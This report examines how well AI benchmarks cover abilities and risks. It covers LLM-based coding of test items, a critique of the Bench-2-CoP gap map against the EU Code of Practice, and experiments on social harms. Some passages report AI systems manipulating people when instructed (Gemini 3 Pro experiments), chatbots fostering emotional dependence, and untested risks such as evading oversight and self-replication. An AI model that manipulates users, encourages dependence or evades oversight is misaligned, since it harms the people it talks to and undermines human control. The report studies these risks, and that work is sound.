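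The OECD figures need the same caution. The students agreed most consistently on facets such as Purpose and Progression, but nearly every evaluation in the sample had the same value on those facets. They disagreed on between a third and a half of the evaluations for Capability, Coverage, Specificity, Adjustability and Ambition. Two of these, Coverage and Specificity, are central to whether a mark in a matrix is meaningful. Coders often had to search other literature to judge them because the descriptions of the evaluations were not enough.

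Questions that allow several answers need a further rule. Bean and colleagues divided the number of options both coders ticked by the number at least one ticked, and counted anything above 0.3 as agreement. If one coder ticks "multiple choice" and "short answer" and the other ticks "multiple choice" and "free response", they share one option out of three, and the score of 0.33 counts as agreement.

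### Coding by language model

Careful human coding is slow. Zhou and colleagues wanted to rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, which makes 289,944 ratings. Their human coders usually took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale. At that speed, one person would need roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the questions. For each rating, the model received a question and the rules for one scale, which describe every level and give three examples of each. It reasoned before giving a number from 0 to 5. To check the results, they drew 50 questions for each scale, with at least three at each level so that rare levels were included. Three people rated each question separately, then met to settle their larger differences.

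Agreement between the model and the people's final ratings averaged 0.86, on an index where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means ratings as scattered as random ones. Before the meeting, the people's agreement with one another averaged 0.83. Some of them had misread terms, lacked the expertise for difficult questions or, after many ratings, could no longer explain their own numbers. DeepSeek-V3, a model that anyone can download, also scored 0.83, while a much smaller model scored 0.74.

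These results support using a strong model with detailed rules, but all five people in the check co-wrote the paper, so they probably understood the scales better than an outsider would. A model can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times. If it misapplies one category, a whole column of the matrix may be wrong, whereas a tired person's mistakes will be more scattered.

Good overall accuracy can hide this kind of problem, so each category needs its own check. When Bean and colleagues compared their automatic screen with human decisions on 50 papers, the final decisions matched for 47, but the model and the people disagreed on 14 about whether the paper introduced a benchmark.

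### Finding concepts that a benchmark never activates

Another approach replaces the hand-made list with concepts from inside a language model. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, which are hard to interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network trained to rewrite those numbers as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Many of these items correspond to recognisable concepts, and software can give each one a short label.

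*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* uses such dictionaries to look for gaps. The researchers feed a benchmark's questions to the model and record how strongly each concept responds, averaging over the length of each question so that long ones do not dominate. They then calculate a coverage score:

coverage = total response of one concept / average total response of all concepts

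If a dictionary had four concepts with totals of 12, 6, 2 and 0, the average would be 5 and the coverage scores would be 2.4, 1.2, 0.4 and 0. The researchers average these scores over all the benchmarks in a collection and call a concept missing if the result is almost zero.

They applied this to ten benchmarks covering facts, mathematics, reasoning, ethics and bias, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. A few concepts dominated, including discussion of English Premier League football. The researchers found that 314 concepts, about 1% of the dictionary, were missing altogether, including regulatory compliance and an assistant explaining why it needs more information.

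Individual benchmarks had much larger gaps, and nine of the ten missed at least 30% of all concepts. Most of these gaps are harmless, so the researchers had another language model pick out the missing concepts that seemed to belong within a benchmark's subject. Social IQA, a test of social understanding, had nothing on instructions about how someone should behave.

The method ranked compilers and computer security among the least represented concepts in SWE-Bench, a software engineering benchmark. This is easy to check by hand, since none of the twelve software projects behind the benchmark is a compiler or a security tool. The coverage scores barely changed when the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping a random fifth of the questions each time. A dictionary from a different model produced similar themes, although the individual concepts did not match one to one.

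The dictionary can cover far more than the benchmarks do, so it avoids the circularity of a list drawn from the catalogue. The method's main weakness is that the dictionary contains only concepts that exist in the model. An ability that the model lacks entirely could be missing from both the dictionary and the benchmarks, and the method would not detect the gap.

A concept's response to a question also doesn't prove that the question tests that concept. Llama 3.1 8B handles only text, yet a concept for adjusting the contrast of images responded to file information and photo-editing tutorials. Some concepts about an assistant's own conduct may be missing partly because the formula measures responses to the questions and not to the model's replies. The method is therefore more useful for suggesting where gaps might be than for proving that they exist.

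### Rating what each question demands

Zhou and colleagues' scales provide a more direct check on what benchmarks test. A rating of 0 means that a question does not need the ability being rated. Each step up from 1 to 5 corresponds very roughly to a tenfold fall in the share of people who could answer, so about one person in a hundred could answer a question at level 3. In a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

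The 16,108 questions came from 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues compared the ratings with the abilities that each benchmark's makers claimed to test. To count as a sensitive test of an ability, a benchmark needed questions with an average demand of at least 2 on that ability's scale and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of at least 1. The spread matters because results from questions with similar demands can't show where a system's ability runs out. To count as a specific test, the benchmark also had to average below 2 on every unrelated scale.

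None of the 20 did well on both counts. The questions in a civil service exam set, presented as a test of logical reasoning, differed mainly in how much knowledge of applied and social sciences they required. A benchmark of medical calculations mostly measured whether a model could find the relevant details in the information provided. Coders who relied on the makers' descriptions would have misclassified both.

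The ratings also showed which abilities the benchmarks barely tested. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reported that most of the benchmarks required no social understanding or spatial reasoning. They had only about 300 questions to assess social understanding, and concluded that recent AI conferences lacked good and varied benchmarks for it.

Their selection rules may have contributed to that shortage. To make automatic grading reliable, they excluded tasks that require long answers or have several acceptable ones. Many situations that call for tact have no single right answer, so the rules could have removed some tests of social understanding. The same rules would remove most tests of writing, and the collection does contain little that tests verbal expression.

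Researchers can test whether the scales predict anything, which they can't do with most taxonomies. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict from the ratings whether a given AI system would answer a question correctly. Given one question the system got right and one it got wrong, the model assigned the first a higher probability 84% of the time on familiar tasks, 81% on new tasks and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. Guessing would score 50%. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

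The supplement tests the scales against other taxonomies, using a formula that needs no training and compares a system's abilities with a question's demands. The scales scored 76%, compared with 70% for Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank learning goals, and 67% for a list of six common uses of AI. This is good evidence for the scales as a whole but weaker evidence for any scale that few questions draw on. Zhou and colleagues argue that social understanding and spatial reasoning should stay among the scales even though they did little to predict success in this collection.

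*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a follow-up analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, identifies a flaw in how the method scores systems. Suppose a question demands level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in natural science, and a system is excellent at mathematics but knows almost no science. The system will probably fail because it lacks the science, but the method counts the failure against its mathematical ability because mathematics is the question's highest demand.

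The analysis also found that at least one model had passed level 5 on every dimension, but the collection has no questions above that level. A column can therefore hold thousands of questions and still have none hard enough for the strongest systems. Zhou and colleagues expect to add higher levels, along with scales for abilities beyond text.

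## Checking a gap map: a worked example

Published gap maps usually include the counts behind their headline figures, so readers can redo part of the work. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 benchmark questions into categories from EU guidance and concluded that widely used benchmarks barely cover the most severe risks of AI. Part of that conclusion holds up when checked, but several of the figures behind it do not.

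The guidance, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), sets out how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risks, which are risks the most capable models could pose to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code is voluntary, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that developers who follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers therefore need to know whether ordinary benchmark scores help show compliance.

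### The list of categories

The final Code names 14 capabilities and 10 propensities as possible sources of systemic risk. Prandi and colleagues used 13 capabilities and 9 propensities. They left out capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights, and they merged misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values into one propensity. The merger does little harm, but the omission means the map could not have shown a gap in tests of those capabilities.

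The wording that the coder saw is a bigger problem. The coder was a language model, and its instructions shortened each category to a few words. One capability in the Code is to "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment". The instructions shortened this to "Self-modification", explained as a model altering its own code or behaviour, and didn't mention a model copying itself to another computer. The map shows no questions on self-replication, but the coder was never explicitly told to look for any.

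### How the sorting worked

Prandi and colleagues first read the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and listed 23 benchmarks the companies used. They selected five and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions, to see whether it did better.

After practising together on 20 questions, five experts coded a sample of 597, with at least 30 from each benchmark. Two or more experts independently coded about a fifth of the sample and settled their disagreements by discussion. The codes for the rest reflect only one person's judgement.

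Three language models coded the same sample, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the experts. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Prandi and colleagues do not report a kappa between the experts, so it is hard to tell how close these scores are to the best achievable. Gemini then coded the whole collection, with instructions to mark a category if the question tested it directly, if a correct answer required it, or if the question's main concern related to it.

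### Raw and normalised shares

The six benchmarks differ enormously in size, so Prandi and colleagues report each category in two ways. The *raw* count adds up all the marked questions. The *normalised share* is the average of the percentages within each benchmark:

normalised share = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₆) / 6

Here p₁ is the percentage of questions in the first benchmark that received the mark, and so on. The table shows both calculations for two propensities, hallucination (presenting false information as fact) and discriminatory bias.

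| Benchmark | Contents | Questions | Hallucination | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 115,700 | 76.6% | 1.2% |
| BBQ | Questions that probe for social stereotypes | 58,492 | 6.9% | 92.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 | 83.0% | 1.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Tasks that earlier models found difficult | 6,511 | 35.8% | 0.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-written questions | 2,500 | 74.1% | 0.3% |
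| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 790 | 93.4% | 7.1% |
| **Raw share** | | 194,955 | 54.7% | 28.6% |
| **Normalised share** | | | 61.6% | 17.2% |

Raw shares mostly describe MMLU and BBQ, which supply 89% of the questions. Normalised shares give TruthfulQA's 790 questions as much weight as MMLU's 115,700. This better reflects what benchmark designers care about, but with only six benchmarks, the result depends heavily on which six are included. Leaving out BBQ would raise the normalised share for hallucination to 73%, and leaving out TruthfulQA would lower it to 55%.

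Recalculating the percentages also shows which questions they are a share of. The abstract describes 61.6% as a share of each benchmark's "regulatory-relevant questions", but using all of each benchmark's questions as the denominator gives exactly that figure. Some totals also differ between tables. The summary lists 104,640 hallucination questions and the breakdown by benchmark lists 106,680, a difference of only 2%. Of the two, the breakdown reproduces the normalised shares.

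The figure for the tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways is more suspicious. Its raw share is below 1%, but its normalised share is 12.35%, all of it from Humanity's Last Exam. Prandi and colleagues infer that this benchmark gives harmful use a high priority, but it has 1,852 marks for harmful use, 1,852 for hallucination and 1,855 for unreliability. Counts that close suggest that Gemini routinely marked the same questions for all three, or that something went wrong in processing. The one question from this benchmark that the paper works through is a puzzle about pushing a boulder around a grid. Reading a few dozen of the questions marked for harmful use would probably settle the matter.

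Capabilities received far fewer marks than propensities. Of the 11,696 capability marks, 9,502 were for processing multiple modalities and 851 for long-horizon planning. Offensive cyber capabilities had 31 questions, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities had 17, and autonomy had 5. Three capabilities had none: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automating AI research. Gemini also found no questions about AI systems colluding or conflicting with one another.

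### Zeros that follow from the selection

Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks because they saw little direct relevance to safety in them. But their instructions to Gemini list writing Python code to analyse data as an example of tool use, so the coding benchmarks that the companies reported would have added many questions to the 191 in that category. Of the 23 benchmarks on the original list, the coding ones were also the most likely to include something resembling AI research.

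The list also included tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Both OpenAI and Anthropic reported these tests. BBQ, TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA also each appeared in two companies' documentation, and all three were among the final six. Prandi and colleagues don't explain why they left out SecureBio's tests, though the questions may have been unavailable. The count of 17 therefore excludes the benchmark on the list that was most obviously about biological threats.

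Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is not exhaustive and that companies commission specialised, often confidential evaluations. They explain that they wanted to examine the evidence companies use in public. That aim is reasonable, but their selection doesn't fit it well. They left out SecureBio's tests, which their own paper shows were part of the public record, and included Humanity's Last Exam, which was absent from the company reports they reviewed. The collection also contains no benchmark built for agents, so it missed the tests of autonomy and multi-agent risk that *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* catalogues.

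A gap map that starts from the risks looks very different. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) looked for public benchmarks relevant to the Code's four specified systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They found usable material for all four and built a public dashboard from 1,188 items in 19 benchmarks.

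That does not refute the zeros in *Bench-2-CoP*, because the two maps have different columns. Emmerson and colleagues designed their safety scores to reflect a model's propensity for harm, and they measure capability with a general index of model performance. All four risks can therefore have a mark on the dashboard while specific capabilities, such as evading oversight, remain unmeasured.

### The extra MMLU questions

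The largest error appears to be in the size of MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes a benchmark of 15,908 questions, 14,079 of them in the test set, but Prandi and colleagues counted 115,700.

TensorFlow's dataset entry for *hendrycks_test* lists an "auxiliary_train" portion of 99,842 questions alongside the real benchmark. Subtracting it from 115,700 leaves 15,858, which is within 50 of the original figure. Prandi and colleagues therefore very likely included training material that does not count towards MMLU scores. For example, EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, scores models only on the test portion.

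If so, developers don't use 51% of the questions in the collection as evidence. The published tables don't show which marks those questions received, but they put upper and lower limits on how many received each mark. For instance, anywhere from none to all of the 15,858 remaining MMLU questions could have a mark for hallucination, and at most 1,366 could have one for bias.

| | As published | Without the training questions |
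|---|---|---|
| Questions in the collection | 194,955 | 95,113 |
| MMLU's share of the collection | 59% | 17% |
| Hallucination, raw share | 55% | 19–36% |
| Bias, raw share | 29% | 57–59% |
| Hallucination, normalised share | 62% | 49–66% |
| CBRN questions | 17 | 1–17 |
| Questions on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research | 0 | 0 |

Bias overtakes hallucination in the raw counts even at the limit most favourable to hallucination. The normalised share is much less sensitive, because it gives MMLU a weight of only one sixth however many questions MMLU has, and hallucination still has the largest share. The zeros stay at zero because removing questions never adds a mark.

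### What the agreement scores cover

Prandi and colleagues use their kappa scores to support the whole map, including the rarest categories. But only 17 of the 194,955 questions are about CBRN, so a random sample of 597 would contain 597 × 17 / 194,955 of them on average, or about 0.05. Their sample wasn't purely random, because it included extra questions from small benchmarks, but allowing for these barely changes the result. There is about a one in twenty chance that the experts' codes were compared with Gemini's on any of the 17.

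The scores are therefore almost no evidence of whether Gemini can recognise a CBRN question, let alone one about evading oversight. Even if the experts had read a random sample of 597 questions and found none about evading oversight, the true proportion could still have been as high as 0.5% (at 95% confidence), or nearly a thousand questions in the full collection.

If Gemini's marks on the sample resembled its marks on the collection, about 34 of its roughly 47 capability marks in the sample would have been for multiple modalities. A pooled kappa for capabilities would then depend mainly on that one category, which has its own problems.

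The zeros are probably still close to the truth for these six benchmarks, since there is no reason for exams in history and physics to test whether a model hides its actions from its supervisors. But this reasoning rests on what the benchmarks contain, and the kappa adds little support. A better check would be to search all the questions for words such as "oversight", "replicate" and "shut down", then have people read the matches.

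### Marks that mean something else

Prandi and colleagues point out that most of the 9,502 questions under multiple modalities contain only text. A geometry question that describes a diagram in words could receive that label, even though a model that cannot process images could answer it. If the experts' agreement with Gemini did rest largely on this category, they must often have accepted such questions too, and the close agreement may reflect a shared mistake.

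The instructions encouraged Gemini to confuse a question's subject with what the question measures. One of their examples is a question about the effects of racial bias in hiring, which Gemini is told to mark for discriminatory bias. A model could give an excellent answer and still discriminate against job applicants. The misalignment category has the same problem. Its 813 questions in the summary table are mostly about ethical theories, and Prandi and colleagues note that they come from philosophy exams in MMLU.

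Hallucination is the most consequential case. Gemini treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a possible hallucination, so it counted 88,648 MMLU questions as relevant to hallucination. But a student who guesses wrong on a multiple-choice exam hasn't made up a source or insisted on a falsehood. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that this approach confuses ignorance with fabrication, and they consider the 738 questions marked in TruthfulQA the serious test.

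They nevertheless carry the full count into their final table, which combines the categories into the Code's four systemic risks.

| Systemic risk | Published coverage | Questions counted | Questions in the most direct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 171,846 | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 1.7% | 3,396 | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 1,595 | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
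| Loss of control | 0.4% | 844 | 0 on evading human oversight |

Marks for hallucination and bias make up 94% of the total for harmful manipulation, which counts a question twice if it has two relevant marks. Questions that Gemini marked for manipulating, persuading or deceiving make up only 0.3% of the collection. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* defines the risk as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and draws particular attention to multi-turn conversations. A hallucination such as a wrong date for a battle is very different from manipulation in this sense.

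Prandi and colleagues conclude from the 88.2% that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping. That does not follow, and it may be the most damaging mistake in the map because a reader could decide that a severe risk needs no more tests. The other errors mostly exaggerate gaps or leave them uncertain.

The totals for the other three risks are inflated too. More than half of the CBRN total comes from the doubtful marks for harmful use in Humanity's Last Exam. Nearly all the questions under loss of control are the ones about ethical theories.

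### What survives

General-knowledge benchmarks cannot serve as evidence about these risks. Even with generous coding rules, Gemini found only 17 CBRN questions and 31 on cyberattacks in the entire collection, and the extra MMLU questions can only have inflated those numbers. Gemini would have to have missed a very large number of questions for any of the six benchmarks to be a useful test of a model's ability to help build a weapon or escape supervision.

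The Code's standards support this conclusion even without any counting. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, developers must evaluate models in ways that draw out their capabilities in practice. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* also requires external validity, meaning that results should be a suitable guide to how a model behaves outside the test. A multiple-choice exam doesn't show what a model could do with tools, several days and a determined user. The Code still gives benchmarks a limited role, accepting scores on relevant lightweight ones as part of the case that a new model is no riskier than one already assessed.

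Prandi and colleagues make the broader claim that the field lacks any standardised method for detecting self-replication, evasion of oversight or automated AI research. Six benchmarks, five of them chosen from company documents and none designed for agents, are too narrow a sample to establish that.

### A checklist for any gap map

- Compare the categories with the document they come from, and read the exact wording that the coders or the model received.
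- For every empty category, ask whether a test of it could have entered the catalogue. If the selection rules would have removed it, the zero says nothing about the field.
- Look up the size of the largest benchmarks in their own documentation. Training questions, duplicates and translations can all inflate a count.
- Recalculate one headline percentage, find its denominator, and see how far it moves when you drop a single benchmark.
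- Multiply a rare category's share by the size of the validation sample. If the answer is only a handful, the overall agreement score tells you little about that category.
- Read twenty or so of the marked questions. Do they measure the ability, or do they just mention it?
- Split any combined score into its parts, especially a high one, since a false impression of good coverage may stop people from building a test.
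- Check that the conclusion is no broader than the catalogue. "None of these six benchmarks tests it" is a much smaller claim than "no test exists".

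## Coverage of effects on people and society

The benchmarks in *Bench-2-CoP* all examine what a model writes. Evaluators have to measure separately whether that text misleads a reader or changes what a whole country believes, because these effects depend on things outside the model. Gap maps show far fewer tests of these effects than of models' outputs.

### One harm at three levels

In May 2023 an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly fell. Weidinger and colleagues cite this case and propose testing for harms at three levels: the system's capability, its interaction with people, and its impact on larger systems such as the press or the economy.

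| Level | Question about misinformation | Typical measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the system produce false or convincingly faked material? | Share of statements that agree with a reference work, realism of images |
| Human interaction | Do people believe it? | Experiments that compare people's beliefs before and after they see it |
| Systemic impact | Does it change what a society knows or trusts? | Surveys of public trust, share of fake material in what people read |

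TruthfulQA and tests that check a model's statements against Wikipedia work at the first level. They measure accuracy, which is an imperfect guide to the harm. A video of a cat scuba diving, for example, is false but misleads nobody. A test of the image generator behind the Pentagon picture could have shown that it drew convincing explosions, an ability that film-makers also want.

Second-level tests need human participants, whom researchers may ask to tell real material from synthetic, or whose opinions they may measure before and after they read the material. Weidinger and colleagues cite several studies in which AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than misinformation written by humans. Such tests can also reveal that a remedy backfires, which no test of the model alone would show. For example, when a platform labels some items as fake, readers may become more inclined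 to believe unlabeled items, including false ones.

Researchers can forecast effects at the third level before a release, but they can measure them only once many people have used the system for some time. They might track trust in the news over several years, or estimate how much of what people read is both synthetic and false. One study compared activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, in places with different access to a generative AI system. If people ask a chatbot instead, they may stop adding to a store of public knowledge. All these measurements are hard to interpret because trust and online habits also change for many other reasons.

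A good result at one level does not guarantee a good result at the next. For example, a more accurate model could lead people to check its answers less often, so its mistakes, though rarer, would spread further.

### The first broad map

Weidinger and colleagues used the three levels to draw the first broad map of tests for social and ethical harm. They and their reviewers gathered every such evaluation they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Each had to be either a test set with a metric or an application of a method such as an experiment, and had to have been used on a generative AI system. Weidinger and colleagues then coded each evaluation by level, output modality and area of harm.

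Three-quarters of the evaluations targeted text output. Only four covered audio and none covered video. Few evaluations went beyond the first level. Coverage was especially thin for three of the six areas of harm: leaks of private or hazardous information, loss of human autonomy, and damage to the economy or the environment.

The selection rules explain some of these gaps. Tests for harmful video existed, but they did not qualify because nobody had applied them to a generative system. Timing explains part of the shortage at the third level. ChatGPT had been available for less than eleven months, which left little time for effects on public trust or employment to appear, and even less for researchers to measure them and publish. The search also relied on what a group of AI researchers knew, so it could have missed relevant work by economists and political scientists.

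Representation harms, such as stereotyping a group or leaving it out, had many more evaluations (83), but 60 of these tested only text. Fourteen of the 83 (17%) covered the association between binary gender and occupation, such as whether a model links nursing with women, and six of those covered nothing else. Weidinger and colleagues list disability, age, religion, nationality and social class among the neglected grounds for discrimination.

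Reuse may explain why so many bias evaluations have the same narrow focus on gender and occupation. Researchers built Winogender and Winobias, two sets of sentences about people in various jobs, to study how language software determines whom a pronoun refers to. Developers later adopted them as general tests of bias in large models. Prominent tests of image generators then used the same pairing of gender and occupation. These tests increased the number of evaluations for representation harms but did little to widen the range of harms that researchers could detect.

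Coverage has improved since 2023. Evaluators now have some tests for sound and video, and developers have begun to report experiments with large numbers of people in their release documents. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind results that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 3 Pro model. Other researchers have paired millions of ChatGPT conversations with surveys of the people who had them.

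The improvement is uneven. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024, since revised) still finds few multi-turn tests. Most of these are designed around a user who is attacking the system, so they reveal little about ordinary users who might come to harm.

### What developers and outsiders report

For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers had published when they released a model, and 248 later sources such as papers and leaderboards. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources, developers alone produced 17, and the other 20 contained developers' results for both their own models and other companies' models.

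Sixteen volunteers scored the documents on seven dimensions of social impact. A 0 meant that a document reported nothing, and a 1 meant that it made only a vague statement, such as "we check for bias". A 2 required concrete results, and a 3 required enough detail about the method for readers to interpret the results. For environmental and financial costs, a developer could earn a 1 just by giving technical details from which others could estimate the costs, such as the type of chip and the running time. When two volunteers independently scored the same 390 items, they agreed 85% of the time.

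Developers scored an average of 0.77, and third parties scored 2.64. This comparison exaggerates how much more careful third parties are, because developers received a 0 for every dimension that a release report did not cover, while a third-party study was scored only on the dimensions it covered. The developers' average also includes their later publications. The average for release reports alone is about 0.56, recalculated from the quarterly averages.

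The 186 release reports could have received 1,302 scores above zero, one for each report on each dimension, but 873 (67%) were blank. Where developers did address a dimension, their average was about 1.7, well below the third-party average of 2.64, so outsiders provide more detail. But slightly more than half of the difference between the two groups comes from dimensions that developers did not address.

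The next table shows where that silence is greatest. Each third-party entry records an outside source's evaluation of one model on one dimension.

| Dimension | Release reports that address it | Third-party entries |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 35% | 386 |
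| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

Third parties partly fill the gaps developers leave on bias and unequal performance, which anyone with access to a model can test. However, half of all third-party entries concern sensitive content, the subject developers already address most often. Third parties have much less information about environmental impact, because they usually need the developer to disclose how much computing power it used and where.

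Environmental reporting became less detailed after the third quarter of 2023. Quarterly scores averaged about 1.1 up to that point and 0.5 afterwards, with only 0.2 for the first nine months of 2025. A changing mix of developers could explain part of the decline, since universities and non-profits reported more on the environment than companies did. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta, for instance, gave detailed results on bias for its early Llama models but only vague statements for its most recent release. In the last quarter studied, average scores for bias and sensitive content recovered to above 1, but the score for environmental costs stayed at 0.18.

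Data and moderation labour covers the pay and working conditions of the people who label training data and review disturbing material. Only 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned it. There were no third-party entries, but this is less informative because Reuel and colleagues searched for evaluations of models and accepted only peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards. Much of what the public knows about this labour comes from journalists and from researchers who interview workers. Reuel and colleagues cite some of this reporting and research to explain why the subject matters, but it would not have qualified as a source.

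The missing entries also affect their conclusion that third parties report in more detail on all seven dimensions, even after allowing for factors such as the type of organisation and the year. Their regression strongly supports this for six dimensions. For labour, the estimated difference is close to zero and extremely uncertain, because there was no third-party work to compare.

The scores measure how fully a document describes an evaluation, so a poor evaluation can earn a 3 if it is well documented. A clearly documented test of gender and occupation would qualify, even though it covers little of what people mean by bias. Reuel and colleagues also left out effects on society, such as those on trust, inequality and the concentration of power, because these depend on how people use a particular product, and they wanted to compare models before anyone builds them into one. Their map therefore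 cannot show whether coverage at the third level has improved since 2023. They also interviewed developers, whose answers help explain the gaps in reporting.

### Harms that need real people and repeated contact

Some harms develop through repeated use of a system, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues call these *interaction harms*. A single reply may give no sign of the problem. For example, it is harmless for a chatbot to tell a lonely user "I'll miss you" one night when they say goodnight, but the same message every night for months might discourage that person from spending an evening with friends.

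Some behaviour appears only after several exchanges. Ibrahim and colleagues report that models' claims to have feelings, or a relationship with the user, occur disproportionately later in a conversation. A standard set of prompts also does not capture differences between users. Models respond differently depending on a user's dialect and apparent identity, and people who treat a chatbot as a friend may get different replies from those who treat it as a tool.

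A longer test with a simulated user would catch some of this behaviour, but it could not show how the behaviour affects a person. Such tests can also be misleading about how the model behaves with people. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced real conversations with synthetic dialogues, the model used manipulative techniques more often.

Their main experiments show why researchers need to measure effects on people directly. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants first rated their position on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

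- a conversation with Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to push one side using specified manipulative techniques
- a conversation with the same model, which had instructions to push one side without inventing facts or deceiving anyone
- a set of cards that favoured one side, with no AI involved.

The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then rated their position again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. The organisations and products were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

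In the policy conversations, another language model looked for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did on three of four measures, but the two did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes of mind, but may not have caused them.

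Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that once experiments have linked a model's behaviour to an effect on people, evaluators can cut costs by testing for the behaviour alone. This approach is promising, but Akbulut and colleagues did not find a dependable link for manipulation. Counting manipulative replies is still worthwhile, because an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning is wrong even if it fails, but the count does not predict how many people will change their minds.

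Results from one setting also predicted results in another poorly. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The outcome measures also capture honest persuasion, so a change of mind in these experiments is not necessarily a harm.

Each participant took part only once, so the experiments could not measure the effects of talking to a chatbot every day. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied this with 2,028 adults, a sample representative of the UK population. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the trial. To vary how actively the chatbot sought a relationship, the researchers modified an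 open model, Llama 3.1 70B, with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait. The resulting chatbots ranged from warm ones that talked about their feelings to cold, formal ones.

A separate group of 1,506 people each had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later. The table compares warm and cold versions, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

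| Advantage of the warm versions | One session | A month of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is | +11 | +4 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +1.3 (not significant) | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI is conscious | +0.9 (not significant) | +4.9 |

The first row compares the first and twentieth sessions of the month-long trial, and the other two rows compare the separate groups. A one-session test would have overestimated how much people enjoy a warm chatbot over time and missed its effects on what they want and believe. Users of the warm versions were also about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional or social health between users of warm and cold versions at the end of the month.

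Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they treat as an early sign of dependence. It appeared in 23% of participants. For every 23 people who received a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern. Attachment peaked at half the maximum warmth. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3 on the same scale, fairly close to that peak.

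These results have two main limits. Kirk and colleagues recruited both groups from the same pool but did not assign people to them at random, so differences between the groups could have other causes. Everyone in the month-long trial used a chatbot, so the comparison of warm and cold versions is sound, but it cannot show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot.

Longer studies are harder to run. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and approached them again about a year later. Only 439 responded, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. According to the paper's title, sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing participants but did not assign anyone to use a companion, so they cannot rule out that people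 whose lives were getting worse turned to chatbots more.

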